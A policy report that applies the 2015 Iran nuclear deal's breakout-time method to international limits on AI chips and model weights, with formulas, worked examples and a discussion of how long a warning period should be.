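# Setting national limits on AI computing power to guarantee a minimum breakout time

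## The proposal and the terms it uses

In this report, an AI pause is an agreement between countries to build no AI system more capable than some fixed level. Inspectors cannot see capability directly, so most proposals limit things they can count: the specialised chips that do the computing, the clusters in which companies wire those chips together, and the files that hold finished models. A few authors set these limits by starting from how long other countries would need to notice and stop a violation, then asking how much computing power a country could hold without being able to reach a dangerous system any sooner. This approach is modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited uranium and centrifuges so that Iran would stay about a year from having enough material for one bomb.

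Negotiators who want to prevent a dangerous system can set a limit at the point where the danger begins, or at a lower point from which reaching the danger would still take a chosen amount of time. A town on a river has the same choice when it sets its flood alarm. If evacuation takes six hours, the alarm must go off at a water level from which the river would still take six hours to reach the doorsteps. The faster the river rises, the lower that level must be.

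The lower line is stricter because it forbids things that are harmless by themselves. A model four-fifths of the way to a dangerous capability may be safe to use, and a limit set at the dangerous capability itself would let every country keep it. But if a country with that model and a large stock of chips could cover the last fifth in two months, while the others need a year to react, the lower line would require it to give up either the model or some of the chips. An essay from September 2026, which explicitly borrows the Iran deal's method, gives a reason to expect the last stretch to be short. AI models already help researchers build their successors, so getting from 80 to 100 per cent of the way should take less time than getting from 60 to 80.

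The limits also have to bind every country that could plausibly build artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI, argues in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that such an AI would threaten everyone, wherever it was built.

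### The units

*Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers. A person who did one every second without sleeping would complete about 32 million in a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Regulators like the measure because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But compute is still a proxy for capability, and the link between the two is an observed regularity rather than a law of nature. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include later refinement and the computing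 a model uses when it runs.

Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model, while the rate of computation depends on the chips. Because chips differ in speed, people convert them into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, taken here as 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

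No real training run reaches that peak, because chips stand idle while data travels between them. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that a run achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, a thousand H100-equivalents would need about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

*Weights* are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Copying them takes far less time than training the model, and anyone with a copy can use the model or develop it further without repeating that training. Several proposals would therefore have inspectors control weights as well as chips.

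*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It can improve without anyone buying new chips. When it doubles, training an equally capable model takes half the compute, just as a car that goes twice as far on a litre needs half the fuel for the same trip.

The term *breakout time* comes from nuclear non-proliferation. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes it as the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one, given where a country starts and what it can do. For AI, it means the time a country would need to reach a defined dangerous capability after it starts breaking the agreement.

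The *warning period* is the minimum breakout time that an agreement is meant to guarantee, and the *permitted stock* is the computing power and weights a country may hold under it. Breakout time is measured from the start of a violation, not from its discovery. If it is twelve months and inspectors take four to notice the violation, other countries have eight left. Those eight months must also fall within the *response window*, the time in which other countries can still respond effectively. A *hidden stock*, meaning chips that inspectors do not know about, harms an agreement because it speeds up the violator and makes the violation harder to detect.

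Breakout time is different from delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for research into new capabilities. They estimate roughly that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which AI speeds up AI research, by a year if the companies comply. Breakout time is how long a company would need to reach that point once it stopped complying. It could be much shorter than a year, because the company could switch the other 85 per cent of its chips to that research.

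### Distance over speed

The prisoner's three hours came from dividing a distance by a speed, and the same relation holds for AI:

**breakout time = distance still to cover ÷ speed of covering it**

In units of compute, this becomes

**T = (C − H) ÷ (N × 10^15 × u)**

where T is the breakout time in seconds, C the training compute that the dangerous capability requires, H the part of it that existing models already cover (the *head start*), N the number of H100-equivalents and u the utilisation. Chips set the speed. Stored weights shorten the distance. Better algorithms can do both, since some reduce the compute that the remaining stretch requires while others get more useful work per second out of the same chips. (A given improvement should enter the sum only once, either as a shorter distance or as a higher speed.)

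A hypothetical example shows how quickly these effects multiply. Suppose the dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP and a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation. Starting from nothing, it would need about 289 days. Three successive changes would each halve the remaining time. Starting with model weights that cover half the required computation would reduce it to 145 days, doubling the number of chips would reduce it to 72, and doubling algorithmic efficiency would reduce it to 36. An agreement that seemed to offer more than nine months would then offer about five weeks.

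The formula is simple enough to mislead. It assumes a constant speed, whereas the September essay argues that speed rises along the way. If speed doubled halfway through the work, the 289 days would shrink to about 217. The formula also leaves out the data, engineers, experiments and few failed runs that would lengthen a real project, though a country that plans its violation carefully could do some of this work beforehand, perhaps without breaking any rule. Nobody knows C, the training compute of a dangerous system, so any figure for it is an estimate, and the error in that estimate carries over in full to the warning period.

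Brundage raises a more basic doubt, writing that AI breakout times could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds "for some very specific but important change". He does not regard this as self-evident, and thinks the most dangerous activities might equally take months or more. But if a permitted model were one small modification away from being dangerous, the breakout time would be close to zero, and no limit on chips that left the model usable could extend it to a year. The lower line can only work if there is still some breakout time to protect, which may mean removing models that countries already have.

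### Who has proposed what

Early proposals set limits on compute without reference to time. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require regulation of those above 10^21. Both limits could be revised at conferences held at least once a year. States would have to report where their large concentrations of chips are and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run. The operative articles do not limit how many chips a state may own or specify a warning period.

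Such a cap still implies a breakout time, but that time depends on the chips a country has. At 40 per cent utilisation, a country with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about nine and a half months to train a model with ten times the compute that Miotti's draft allows, while a country with 100,000 would need three days. The same treaty limit would therefore give the two countries' neighbours very different amounts of notice.

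Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds for international agreements at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. Some mark where oversight begins, and others mark the point beyond which only an international laboratory may go. Still, it seems hard to choose among them without first saying what the threshold has to guarantee, and a minimum warning period would at least provide a criterion.

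*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open questions, including how long an actor would take to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of capability from different starting points. It raises this question in connection with countries that hold each other back by threatening sabotage, but the answer also matters for a pause. MIRI's draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, published in November 2025, sets thresholds for training runs and chip clusters. A reader can calculate a breakout time from these thresholds, but they were not derived from one.

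Three contributions followed in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Is a pause enforceable*, from July, compares eight proposals and estimates where enforcement breaks down. If nobody is actively hiding chips, a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This result covers what inspectors can find, but not how much time they would have to find it. In the same month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", based on a US–China agreement that lets computing power keep growing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe the plan as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to pace AI development. Under an agreement that allows such growth, the breakout time keeps changing because N in the formula keeps rising.

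The September essay is the clearest example of choosing the warning period first and then setting limits to achieve it. It proposes a period of at least two to three years, with the permitted models and chips set to match. A stricter limit on one can offset a looser limit on the other. For example, a pause that allows a stronger model and N chips might give about the same breakout time as one that allows a weaker model and 2N chips. However, the essay never gives N a value, and it leaves the design of chip controls to others. It therefore lacks the kind of calculation that produced specific centrifuge numbers in the Iran deal.

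### Official status

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly proposed limits of this kind. The September essay's author hurried to publish before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington late that month. The two leaders agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They also set up a regular dialogue, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI, and that the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue". An incident channel would help one government alert the other, but it would not make the alert come any earlier.

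The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, made no progress on the idea. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged safety coordination, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit how many chips either country can hold. The US does restrict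 China's access to chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US curbs among the strains on relations that week, but these restrictions are unilateral, not a ceiling that both governments accept and inspect.

Opinion inside the industry is divided. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, quoted by Lifland and colleagues, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so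 in his view a deal such as Plan A or the MIRI draft is probably necessary.

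## How the 2015 Iran nuclear deal turned one year into limits on centrifuges and uranium

When American negotiators entered the nuclear talks with Iran, Iran could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb within weeks. A former US nuclear official recalls in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) that the negotiators were told to extend this to one year, which seemed long enough for other governments to respond, and to keep it there for a decade or more. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it above 3.67 per cent. Those limits can be derived from the one-year target with a little physics and one division.

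### Enrichment as a quantity of work

About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that fuels a nuclear explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. *Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235, to between 3 and 5 per cent for most reactor fuel and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a compound that easily turns into gas, so fast that the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers link about 170 into a cascade. The cascades that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

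Engineers measure the effort in *separative work units* (SWU), which do for enrichment roughly what FLOP do for AI training. Suppose F kilograms of feed go in, and P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted waste come out, with uranium-235 shares of x_F, x_P and x_T. Then

**F = P + T** and **F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T**

**SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

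The first two equations track the uranium, and the third gives the work needed to separate it. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 newsletter post, uses them to calculate that producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent takes about 8.5 kilograms of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU. The post describes its own sums as "cartoonish".

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Removing 113 of the other 139 leaves one in 27, or 3.7 per cent, which is the level used in reactor fuel. Removing another 26 leaves nearly pure uranium-235. A country with a store of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

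### From the limits to twelve months

A rough version of the calculation has four steps:

1. *The work for one bomb.* The usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium. Making it takes about 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium as an intermediate product. That is 4,700 SWU to produce the intermediate and another 1,000 to finish it, or 5,700 in all.
2. *The credit for the permitted stock.* The 300-kilogram limit counts the weight of the hexafluoride. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put the uranium in it at 203 kilograms. At 4.7 SWU each, these save Iran about 950 SWU.
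3. *The speed.* Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 5,060.
4. *The time.* (5,700 − 950) ÷ 5,060 = 0.94 years, or a little over eleven months.

This has the same form as the formula for AI, with enrichment work in place of training compute and the uranium stock as the head start.

This illustration leaves out the time Iran would have lost rearranging its cascades for higher enrichment and the time it would have gained by installing extra machines along the way. Strategic Simplicity includes both in a month-by-month calculation, with Iran adding two cascades each month. Iran has its 1,000 kilograms of intermediate uranium after seven months and could finish the bomb material in just under two more, but the time needed to rearrange the cascades brings the total closer to a year. Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and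 International Security in Washington, use a calculator that they adjusted with simulations of Iran's cascades. It gives 12.4 months for January 2016, when the limits took effect, in line with the US government's figure of 12.

The estimates agree partly by luck. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, also arrived at twelve months, but it assumed a 16-kilogram bomb needing 4,000 SWU and slower centrifuges producing 0.79 SWU a year each, and it did not count the existing uranium stock. Olli Heinonen, once a senior inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), assumed about 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Combining his 5,000 SWU with the Wisconsin Project's slower centrifuges gives 15 months, while combining the Wisconsin Project's 4,000 SWU with centrifuges producing 1 SWU a year gives nine and a half. A year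 was a reasonable central estimate, with several months of uncertainty on either side.

### Why the deal capped both machines and uranium

The official quoted in Defense One compares the variables to sliders, where one can move up without changing the breakout time if another moves down. The table repeats the rough calculation with one or two inputs changed. The times are illustrative, and where the calculation gives only a few weeks, the real breakout time would be longer.

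| Case | Work left (SWU) | Output per year (SWU) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal's limits | 4,750 | 5,060 | 11 months |
| No enriched uranium at all | 5,700 | 5,060 | 13.5 months |
| Twice as many IR-1s | 4,750 | 10,120 | 5.6 months |
| 5,060 newer IR-2m machines, at 3.6 SWU each | 4,750 | 18,200 | 3.1 months |
| Enough 3.67% uranium for one bomb | 1,000 | 5,060 | 2.4 months |
| The 300 kg enriched to 20% instead | 570 or less | 5,060 | 6 weeks or less |
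| 1,500 IR-1s, enough 3.67% uranium for one bomb | 1,000 | 1,500 | 8 months |

Before the deal, Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s and 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for about eleven bombs. Albright and Burkhard estimate that its breakout time was 2.2 months. Cutting the centrifuges to 5,060 without reducing the uranium would have achieved little, as the fifth row shows; the Wisconsin Project calculates 2.9 months for that case. Cutting only the uranium would also have achieved little, since 18,000 machines could do 4,750 SWU in just over three months. Breakout time reaches a year only when both limits apply and the enrichment level is limited too, because uranium at 20 per cent has already had about nine-tenths of the enrichment work done.

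The negotiators could also trade one limit against the other. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank critical of the emerging deal, the United States first proposed only 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, but Iran wanted more (FPRI, 2015). Once the United States accepted several thousand, a nominal one-year breakout time required Iran to give up nearly all its low-enriched uranium, which the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser had called "stored enrichment work".

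The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) closes several ways around these limits. Iran had to sell its excess uranium abroad or dilute it to the natural level. It could not enrich uranium at its underground Fordow plant for 15 years. It could research better centrifuges, but not accumulate enriched uranium in the process. Surplus centrifuges went into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. Inspectors were also to track uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the main centrifuge parts for 20.

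The centrifuge limit lasted ten years and the uranium limits fifteen. Iran's long-term plan for the years in between was confidential until the Associated Press obtained it. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), by the Institute for Science and International Security, analyses that plan. In years 11 to 13, Iran would install between 2,500 and 3,500 advanced centrifuges, or fewer if each had more capacity, and raise its total capacity from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 12,500. The Institute estimated that the breakout time would be four months by the end of year 13. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, had told readers in *Appendix D* that capacity would stay the same in those years.

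### What the figure left out

Breakout time covered only the period until Iran had enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would need more time to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, build the explosive device around it and fit the weapon to a missile. Former US officials have estimated about a year for this work, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put Iran six months from having the material and two years from having a bomb. People who quote breakout time as the time to a bomb therefore overstate the urgency. Albright and Burkhard still think the measure should end at the material. Weapons work can go on in small secret sites, perhaps for years beforehand, so producing the enriched uranium may be the last stage that outsiders can see.

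The stored centrifuges caused a sharper dispute. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would break the deal and leave about 14,000 spare machines in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use them but argues that it would do so slowly. Iran had installed about 11,000 centrifuges in its fastest two years, and carelessly installed machines tend to break. Inspectors would almost certainly notice thousands of them leaving storage. The article also opposes destroying the spares, because Iran would then want a factory for replacements, and a legal factory would make a secret one harder to spot.

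That answer works well for the IR-1s but less well for about 1,000 IR-2m machines, each equivalent to three or four IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard calculate that reinstalling the IR-2m machines would have cut the breakout time to seven or eight months, and they say that US and French officials privately acknowledged that the twelve-month figure did not account for these machines. When Iran began breaking the limits in 2019, it put IR-2m machines back into use early on. The twelve-month figure therefore depended on an optimistic assumption about which machines a violator would reinstall first.

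The one-year calculation left out secret plants, which was its largest omission. US intelligence thought a hidden route to the bomb, or "sneak-out", was more likely than an open dash at the declared plants. Relying on secret sites alone would take much longer than an open dash, according to Defense One. Combining secret and declared sites is more dangerous. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a hidden hall of 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about three months if it were supplied with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere.

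Concealment also leaves less time to respond. For the terms then under discussion, with 6,500 centrifuges, Heinonen estimated a total breakout time of seven to eight months. He expected the IAEA to notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran hid its work, laboratory analysis of samples would take at least two months and repeat samples another month, which he reckoned would leave only three or four months to act. He also worried about "creep-out", in which a country exceeds a limit a little at a time and no single step seems worth a crisis.

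### Breakout time as a forecast and as a design tool

The Arms Control Association argues against relying on breakout estimates alone. Breakout time measures a country's capability but not its intentions, and people use the term without agreeing on its assumptions. It counts only the uranium for one bomb, although a government with a single untested weapon would invite attack without having much of a deterrent. It also makes the date when the material would be ready look like a deadline, which can become an argument for bombing before then. Iran's behaviour supports the distinction between capability and intentions. Between May 2019 and June 2020, its breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six, yet it told the IAEA about its breaches in advance, and the US State Department concluded that it had not decided to build a weapon.

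Those who defend breakout time as a measure expect less of it. The Brookings article describes it as "usefully quantitative" and as a way for negotiators to compare packages of limits. Albright and Burkhard treat it as a realistic worst case, the appropriate basis for assessing a risk that nobody can express as a probability. The Association itself calls the longer breakout time a critical benefit of the deal.

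These positions differ less than they seem to. A negotiator choosing between 5,000 and 6,500 centrifuges needs a measure that changes with the number of centrifuges, which a country's intentions cannot provide. The Association's criticisms apply mainly to breakout time as a forecast of what Iran would do. Its worry about deadlines also applies to designing a limit, because a published warning period gives every side a date to argue about.

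### The number after 2018

The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at around twelve months. Iran began exceeding the limits that May, and by February 2020 Albright and Burkhard's central estimate had fallen to 3.8 months. *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (Levite, 2021) gives about three months for February 2021. The US secretary of state warned that it could fall to a few weeks. That year Iran had more than a thousand advanced centrifuges and was enriching to 60 per cent.

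In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which the IAEA has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second round of strikes began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's last count was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Inspectors have not been able to check that stock since June 2025, and they do not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Outsiders therefore lack the two figures they need to calculate Iran's breakout time, the size of its uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges. In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman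 and Acton, 2026), the physicist James Acton warns that the wrecked plants are a poor guide to what Iran would need to make a bomb, because Iran built them to look like a civilian programme and a bomb needs far fewer centrifuges.

The 2026 talks between the US and Iran returned to the same variables as the 2015 deal. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) lists enrichment limits, the uranium stock, dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. In June the two governments agreed a memorandum. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), US officials said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. Acton, however, saw only a vague commitment to discuss the nuclear programme. By late November the negotiations had stalled over the uranium stock, Webindia123's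 *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported, and Iran was still refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites.

Even a much stricter deal would now give less warning than the 2015 deal did. Strategic Simplicity estimates that Iran's breakout time would be only six or seven months even if it started with no enriched uranium and no centrifuges, the strictest possible limits. In 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, with machines rated at around 6 SWU each. At that rate, it could add more capacity every month than the 2015 deal allowed in total. The estimate assumes that Iran still has the machines or can make them, which nobody outside the country can confirm after the bombing. Still, it shows that cutting existing stocks of centrifuges and uranium restores only part of the breakout time once a country can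 add enrichment capacity quickly.

The limits have a fairly good record of giving the promised warning, which is a separate question from whether the warning kept the deal alive. While the limits held, the US intelligence estimate of Iran's breakout time matched the one year they were designed to guarantee. When Iran abandoned them, its breakout time shrank over many months while inspectors watched. Iran never tried to break out from within the limits, so the twelve-month figure was never tested, and the IR-2m problem suggests that a determined violator might have needed only seven or eight months.

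A year's warning did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran and that Iran was bombed anyway, though he thinks the crisis might not have happened had the deal survived. The September essay that applies the deal's method to AI attributes the deal's collapse to politics unrelated to its design. That seems mostly right, but the limits were due to loosen after ten years, and opponents of the deal made much of the expiry date. The collapse also did lasting damage to the method because, as Levite points out, nobody can take back what Iran's engineers learned after 2018.

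### Uranium, chips and weights

Much of this applies to AI. Chips, like centrifuges, are scarce and countable. The long-term plan for Iran expressed the capacity of different centrifuges in SWU, as H100-equivalents do for different chips. It also provided for adjusting the number of centrifuges every eight months as their measured performance changed. Model weights, like enriched uranium, store work already done. Brundage expects the chip supply chain to be simpler to monitor than the nuclear one, because the most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer, TSMC, and one maker of the machines that print them, ASML.

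A permitted AI model would reduce warning time by more than the comparison with uranium suggests. A stockpile of enriched uranium reduces the enrichment left to do but doesn't make the centrifuges faster, whereas a strong AI model also speeds up the remaining research. The compute needed to train a dangerous AI is also much less certain than the uranium needed for a bomb, where experts on Iran disagreed over whether the amount was 16 kilograms or 27.

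Iran also started from a different position. It had no bomb, and it could give up most of its centrifuges with little practical effect because Russia had a ten-year contract to fuel its only power reactor. AI chips already exist in very large numbers, many of them outside any inspection, and businesses depend on them. The Wisconsin Project calculated that making the fuel for Iran's one reactor would take about 126,500 IR-1 centrifuges, which could instead produce enough uranium for 25 bombs a year. If Iran had needed to make its own fuel, no limit on centrifuges could have allowed this while keeping the breakout time at a year. Countries that run AI services on a large scale face a similar problem with their chips.

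The largest difference is who accepted the limits. In 2015 six powers, five of them with nuclear weapons, agreed on restrictions that applied only to Iran and offered sanctions relief in return. They also wrote into the deal that its measures should set no precedent for any other state. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, and each would be subject to inspection while also being the main enforcer against the other. After the United States left the Iran deal, Iran's breakout time stayed at about a year until Iran began to break the limits. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the country leaving would be one whose own chips had been limited, and its breakout time could start running that day.

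## How long the warning period should be

A warning period has to cover everything that happens between the start of a violation and the moment a response works. Inspectors must notice that something is wrong and confirm that it is a violation rather than a faulty meter or a clerical error. Governments must decide what to do. Their decision must then take effect, so that the violator's chips stop before the dangerous system exists. The warning is long enough only if

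**detection + confirmation + decision + effect < breakout time**

In *Inflection Point*, the security scholar Colin Kahl defined an Iranian "breakout capability" as the point at which Iran could make bomb material so quickly, or so secretly, that other countries could not detect it and respond in time. At that point the same condition fails, either because speed has shortened the breakout time or because secrecy has lengthened the time needed for detection.

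Suppose inspectors visit each data centre every three months, and a country starts cheating the day after a visit, so nobody checks for three months. If confirming the violation takes two more months, deciding what to do takes three and responding takes one, the total is nine months. A breakout time of ten months would leave a month to spare, but eight months would be too short even if everyone kept to the timetable.

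If breakout time is close to the gap between inspections, it could run out before anyone detects the violation. Crisis Group quotes a senior US diplomat who feared this in Iran, where inspectors came in person about once a week and breakout time was heading towards "the margin of error". For AI, some violations will take longer to detect than others. Brundage thinks outsiders could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would find the largest hundred much harder. They might also struggle to see whether a company had disabled an important safety feature. An agreement therefore has to allow enough time to detect even the slowest-to-detect violation that could lead to a dangerous system.

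Almost nobody has estimated the whole sum for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts the shortest workable response window at 6.89 months in one illustrative example.

### Why negotiators chose a year for Iran

The one-year target seems to have started as a guess about what the White House would accept. Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean?* traces its first prominent mention to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, until recently President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility". Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014), which called the measure arbitrary and highly political, reports that Secretary of State John Kerry told senators in April 2014 that he wanted more than a year but might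 settle for six to twelve months. By October Kerry was promising at least a year, and by February 2015 the British foreign secretary was calling it the "key red line".

In March 2015 a reporter asked a senior US official why the target breakout time was one year instead of nine or fifteen months. According to a hostile column, PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), the official first said the decision was so old that they would have to check, then cited complicated calculations with a secret model. At a briefing the next day, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), another official said that each of the six powers used its own model to calculate the breakout time under a proposal, and that their results were "remarkably similar".

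Those models could show whether a package of limits gave a breakout time of a year, but not whether a year was enough, because that depends on how long other countries would take to respond. The Wisconsin Project concluded that the reasons for choosing a year were "not clear".

How long the warning period should be depends largely on the planned response. The Wisconsin Project argued that new sanctions could not work within a year, so the one-year target relied on a threat of military force. It cited the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought no financial sanctions would sway a government desperate enough to break the deal openly. But Levite thought a year would have given diplomacy an adequate chance, and three months a much smaller one. Bombing needs much less notice than sanctions or diplomacy, so a government that wants to keep peaceful options open has to ask for a longer period.

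Critics also thought the negotiators had underestimated how long it would take to confirm a violation and decide how to respond. The Israeli analyst Emily Landau, writing in The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, doubted that the process would run as smoothly in practice as on paper. Mosaic's *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014) quotes her prediction of disputes over interpretation and political constraints "at every turn". Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* points out that Washington would first have to validate its own evidence through a bureaucratic process.

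### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA chooses a period more systematically. It starts with the *conversion time*, which is how long a country would need to turn a given nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses this to decide how quickly inspectors should detect a theft, and that deadline determines how often they inspect. The table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's safeguards glossary with the detection goals in NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020).

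| Material a country diverts | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the country already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. An AI agreement could similarly assume that the violator has its data, code and engineers ready and lacks only the computing power.

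*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Thomas Cochran, 2005) also examines a weakness in the table. For bomb-grade metal, the detection goal is about three times the conversion time, so inspectors could meet their goal and still find the theft weeks after the bomb parts were finished. Cochran considered a conversion time of 7 to 10 days realistic. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

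Shortening the goal to ten days would not solve the problem, because ten days is not even enough time for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a bomb's worth of this material.

For an AI agreement, it would make sense to start by subtracting the response time from the warning period. If the warning period is a year, and confirming a violation, deciding what to do and acting take six months, inspectors have at most six months to detect the violation. If a permitted model is only days away from being dangerous, Cochran's remedy applies, and countries should not keep it.

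### The argument for two to three years

The September essay proposes a breakout time of at least two to three years. Its author would be content with one year but wants a margin for error, arguing that any estimate of the time remaining could be badly wrong because each advance in AI speeds up the next. An agreement designed to give one year might give only four months, so the author would much rather design it for three years and risk getting one.

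If the true breakout time could be as short as the central estimate divided by *k*, then guaranteeing a warning period of *W* requires a central estimate of at least *k × W*. If the estimate could be three times too long, for example, guaranteeing one year requires a central estimate of three years.

| Estimated breakout time | Shortest true time if the estimate is 1.5 times too long | 2 times too long | 3 times too long |
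|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | 16 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 years | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The lower end of the essay's range therefore protects a full year only if the estimate is no more than twice too long.

The essay does not calculate how large the error might be, but smaller errors could easily combine to reach a factor of three. Overestimating the remaining distance by a factor of two and underestimating the violator's speed by half would be enough, because the two errors multiply. The estimate is even more sensitive to error when the violator has a head start. Suppose a dangerous system is thought to need 100 units of training compute and existing models cover 80, leaving 20. If the true requirement is 87, only 7 remain, so a 13 per cent error in one number has cut the breakout time to about a third of the estimate.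 For a country starting from nothing, the same error would shorten the breakout time by only 13 per cent.

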